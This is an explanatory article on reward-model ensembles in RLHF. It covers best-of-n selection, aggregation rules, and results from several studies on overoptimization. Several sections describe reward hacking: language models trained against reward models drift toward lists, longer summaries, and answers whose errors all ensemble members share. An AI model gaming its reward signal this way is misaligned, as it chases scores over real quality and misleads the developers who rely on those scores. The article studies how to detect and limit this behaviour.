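A language model can give many answers to the same question. Developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score those answers and return the one with the highest score, or to guide further training. The reward model learns from a limited set of human judgments, and a search for high scores can find answers unlike any that people judged. When that happens, refits of the reward model often give different answers the highest score, and sometimes they all give a high score to the same bad answer.

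### Training on pairs of answers

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to a prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer that returns a single score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer the first as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the function that turns a two-class logit gap into a probability. A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the score of the preferred answer and r₋ is the score of the other. This loss is two-class cross-entropy, so reward models can become overconfident for the same reason as classifiers.

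A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a model that adds 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt fits the data just as well. An ensemble that uses the lowest score would never use that model's score for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this problem by adding a small penalty to the loss that keeps the average score of each pair close to zero.

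Even on ordinary pairs of answers, reward models predict preferences only roughly. The models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained to judge summaries scored the preferred summary higher in 66% to 71% of cases. People don't fully agree with each other either, and Quan (2024) reports in *DMoERM* that two annotators of the same answers agreed 74% of the time.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model's weights stay the same, but the answers that users see come from a different distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one is

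log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the language model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over these selected answers. Their average log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

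The table also gives the chance that the n answers include one of a kind that the language model writes once in 1,000 attempts.

| n | Divergence | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | above 99.99% |

The formula is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise. For example, if the language model always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero for every n. The formula doesn't include the reward model, so a small divergence doesn't mean the reward model's scores are reliable.

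### How the search for high scores creates a shift

Suppose the 1-in-1,000 answer is nonsense that gets a very high score. Such answers hardly affect the reward model's accuracy on typical pairs, but with n = 64 the user would receive one about 6% of the time. A larger n gives more chances to find both good answers and overrated ones. This is the optimizer's curse, with the added problem that the scores may be least reliable on unusual answers.

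Reinforcement learning can move further from the training pairs. It repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so an answer that was extremely rare can become the usual one. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for divergence from the original language model, but this penalty also discourages real improvements.

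If the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, researchers call the result overoptimization or reward hacking.

### The mean, the minimum and a variance penalty

An ensemble of reward models can limit the damage if its members overrate different answers. The developer has to decide how to combine their scores. In this invented example, three reward models score four answers. Each of the last three columns shows the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

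| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 0.5 | **3.5** | 0.5 | 4.5 | **3.05** | 1.25 | −1.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | **2.0** | 2.0 | 2.80 | **2.00** | 1.0 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | **1.5** |
| D | 1, 1, 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

The mean selects A, the minimum selects B, and the variance penalty with λ = 1 selects C. The two cautious rules avoid a bad answer if A is nonsense that two of the models overrate, but they reject an excellent one if the third model is wrong about A.

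With λ = 1, the penalty selects C even though all three models give B a higher score. B loses because one of its scores is much higher than the others. Its penalized score is 1.0, below the lowest score that any model gave it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, warn of this problem and derive a rule that avoids it:

−β log( average of e^(−r/β) ),

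where the average runs over the reward models' scores r. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. For normally distributed scores the rule equals a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so λ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. With that value, A gets 1.05, B gets 2.20 and C gets 1.50, so B wins.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so with λ = 0.5 the winner changes from B to C. A small ensemble estimates the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, with λ set to 1/(2β), but they base this on mathematics rather than experiments with language models.

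### A larger reward model as judge

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules. To measure overoptimization without the cost of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. This model labeled the better answer in each training pair and later scored the results. The reward models under test were much smaller, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In one version of the data, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

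Their ensembles normally had five members, all trained on the same pairs with different seeds. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, so the seed changed only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With correct labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single 44-million-parameter reward model. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75%, but only the mean eventually overoptimized.

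In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers also penalized divergence. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final answers considerably worse.

Disagreement between members helps explain this result. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when reinforcement learning maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when it also penalized the variance. Maximizing the mean therefore led the language model towards answers on which the members disagreed.

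Ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, and both usually did better than ensembles of three. The cautious rules also helped with the largest reward models and with different amounts of training data.

The design favours ensembles in one respect, because the label errors were random and didn't consistently favour any kind of answer. Human labels can be systematically biased, for example towards long answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn the same bias. The gold model may also have such biases, and its scores can't expose the ones it shares with the ensemble.

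### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and varied the earlier pretraining stage. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times on every task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and which part of a large text collection the model was trained on, so changing the seed also changed the data.

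The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. For the largest models judging summaries, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points. The table shows how often two of these models agreed on the best summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
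| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Larger reward models were not more consistent. With 64 summaries and the same pretraining, agreement fell from 59% for the smallest models to 43% for the largest. With different pretraining, agreement was 30% for the smallest and 26% for the largest.

As with the lists of molecules, low agreement doesn't prove that either choice is bad. The scores are a better measure of how much was lost. The largest models gave a random summary 0.67 points on average. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 according to the model that picked it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining and 2.35 according to models with different pretraining. Most of the improvement over a random summary remained when a different model did the scoring, but 11% of it was lost with a new fine-tuning seed and 24% with a new pretraining seed. The loss was smaller with the same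 pretraining because those models share some of each other's overestimates.

The results of the five-member ensembles reflected this difference. The table gives the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model.

| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
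|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

How the scores were combined mattered less than the seeds. Among the largest ensembles with different pretraining, taking the minimum score reached 88.3% on summaries, while taking the mean reached 90.0%. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models on summaries.

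Reinforcement learning produced much larger differences. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant answers after training against the smallest reward models. A lower penalty weight lets the language model move further from its original answers.

| Weight of the divergence penalty | Single | Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
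| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The single reward model's results deteriorated first, and those of the ensemble whose members had different pretraining deteriorated last. But that ensemble's score also fell at the lowest weight, so the more varied ensemble delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

The judge in these tables was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have the same errors and fail to detect them. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, as a judge. Its ratings also favored the ensembles over single models, but showed more overoptimization.

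### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the answers, using ensembles whose members had different pretraining. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Both the ensembles and their individual members rewarded these changes.

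Summary length shows why disagreement between reward models gives so little warning. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and each reward model learns to add about 0.010 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between refits. A summary 5 words longer than usual gains 0.05 points, and one 200 words longer gains 2 points. The standard deviation at 200 words is only 0.2, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts just 0.02. The penalized score would keep rising until the summary was 10,000 words longer than usual.

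Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a general account of this limit. They write each reward model's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and part of the error may be common to all the models. If the common part has variance C, each model's own part has variance U, and there are J models, then

- the error of the average score has variance C + U/J;
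- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance between the models' scores, is U(J − 1)/J.

The second expression, for disagreement, leaves out the common part, C. For five models with C = U = 0.5, the error variance is 0.60 and the disagreement is 0.40. With C = 0.9 and U = 0.1, the error variance rises to 0.92 but the disagreement falls to 0.08, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the one with the larger error variance.

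If every reward model in an ensemble overrates an answer by 2 points, the answer gets the same scores as if it really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

The common error does more harm when the reward models choose from more answers. If the average score has a normally distributed error with variance v, the expected overestimate of the highest-scoring of K answers is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Going from 4 answers to 64 raises this bound from 1.67 to 2.88 standard deviations. Adding more models reduces U/J, but v never falls below C.

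Afrin and Shihab also measured how much the errors of existing reward models overlap. Four models together reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The errors may be somewhat less correlated than this, because the researchers measured them against another reward model's scores, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four models share.

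### Ten heads on one frozen model

Retraining a whole reward model several times takes a lot of computation, so some developers retrain only its last layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten "independently trained" reward models that give the same answer very different scores. According to its appendix, all ten are output layers, or heads, on a single copy of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters.

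The researchers first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the model, and trained all ten heads together. Each head is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features, so the ten heads have only 20,480 trainable weights in total.

On four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for an answer ranged from about 3 to 14, with an average above 4 on each set. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% probability of being preferred. Part of this variance could come from some heads scoring all answers higher than other heads do, which wouldn't affect which answer is chosen. But the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially from head to head.

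The source of this disagreement is less clear than the paper suggests. With frozen features, fitting a head is like fitting an ordinary regression. If the training pairs cover all the features and no head can rank every pair correctly, longer training would bring all ten heads to the same weights. But the heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, so much of the measured spread may come from their random starting weights rather than from a shortage of data.

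This leftover randomness can still be useful because training barely changes a head's weights in directions where the training answers hardly differ, so the heads may disagree more about answers with unusual features. The randomness works somewhat like the random prior functions that researchers add to ensembles.

But the heads can't reveal an error in the features they share. If feature collapse gives a correct proof and one with a false step almost identical features, every head gives them almost the same score. If pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning made the features of long answers resemble those of good ones, that resemblance affects all ten heads. The heads also don't show how much the score would change with other preference pairs, since all ten were trained on the same ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even reward models fine-tuned in full from a shared pretraining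 run had many errors in common, and heads on a frozen model share far more.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to control how much training changes the language model. Ordinary PPO maximizes the score minus log(π/π₀), where π is the answer's new probability and π₀ is its original one. Their version multiplies the logarithm by σ², the variance of the ten scores, so the penalty for raising an answer's probability is larger when the heads disagree more about its score.

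They state that the best probabilities under this kind of penalty are proportional to π₀ exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the average score and β is a constant. This can't be correct, because adding 10 points to every score would change the probabilities the formula gives without changing which probabilities are best. The proof divides by σ² inside an average, which changes the problem when σ² differs between answers. The correct formula replaces R with R minus a constant chosen for each prompt. The experiments don't depend on the formula, because PPO works on the penalized score directly.

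To test the method, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, 80 times with each version of PPO. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge.

| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the score between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs that scored below the original model | 29% | 5% |

The average scores don't differ significantly, so the benefit is a lower risk of a bad run. The measured variances were mostly well above 1, which also made the new penalty stronger overall. That alone would keep the language model closer to its starting point and reduce the spread between runs. But it would probably also have reduced the average improvement, which didn't happen. A comparison with an equally strong but uniform penalty would show how much of the smaller spread comes from the penalty's overall strength.

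Six further comparisons used larger language models, including Mistral-7B, with Gemini and DeepSeek models scoring the answers. The scoring models gave each answer a range of scores. Training used a random score from that range, and the final evaluation used the midpoint. The share of runs that scored below the original model fell in all six comparisons. But this setup assumes that the midpoint is right, so it can't test what happens when the scoring model is consistently wrong.

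### Newer tests of cautious selection

The 2023 finding that reward models share errors has held up better than the case for pessimistic rules. Still, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a suitably chosen pessimistic rule does strictly better than best-of-n in a simple model where answers are normally distributed and the reward is linear in their features.

Afrin and Shihab found no clear advantage on real answers. They used five reward models to select from 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and they could check whether the selected answer was correct. On 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

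| Selection rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

A difference of one problem is no evidence that caution helps. The mean of five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It still selected a wrong answer on 32 of the 44 problems with a correct answer to choose from. The language model that wrote the answers was very small and got only 3% of them right, so the results may differ for a better one.

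More information about what makes an answer good may improve a reward model more than extra seeds do. Quan trained separate scorers for particular qualities, such as empathy in role-play, and a small network to combine their scores. The combined scores matched human preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the other methods tested, which included ensembles combined by the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty. However, another language model labelled the separate qualities, so all the scorers could have learned its mistakes.

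The reward models in these ensembles are small by current standards. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters in Coste and colleagues' experiments and 3 billion in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between reward models with different pretraining didn't disappear as the models grew. Afrin and Shihab caution that their results may not extend to the largest language models.

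Mathematics also has the advantage that a program can check the answers. For open-ended questions, a developer has to compare the ensemble with people or with another model. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An ensemble could therefore pass a check against one of these models and fail against the other.
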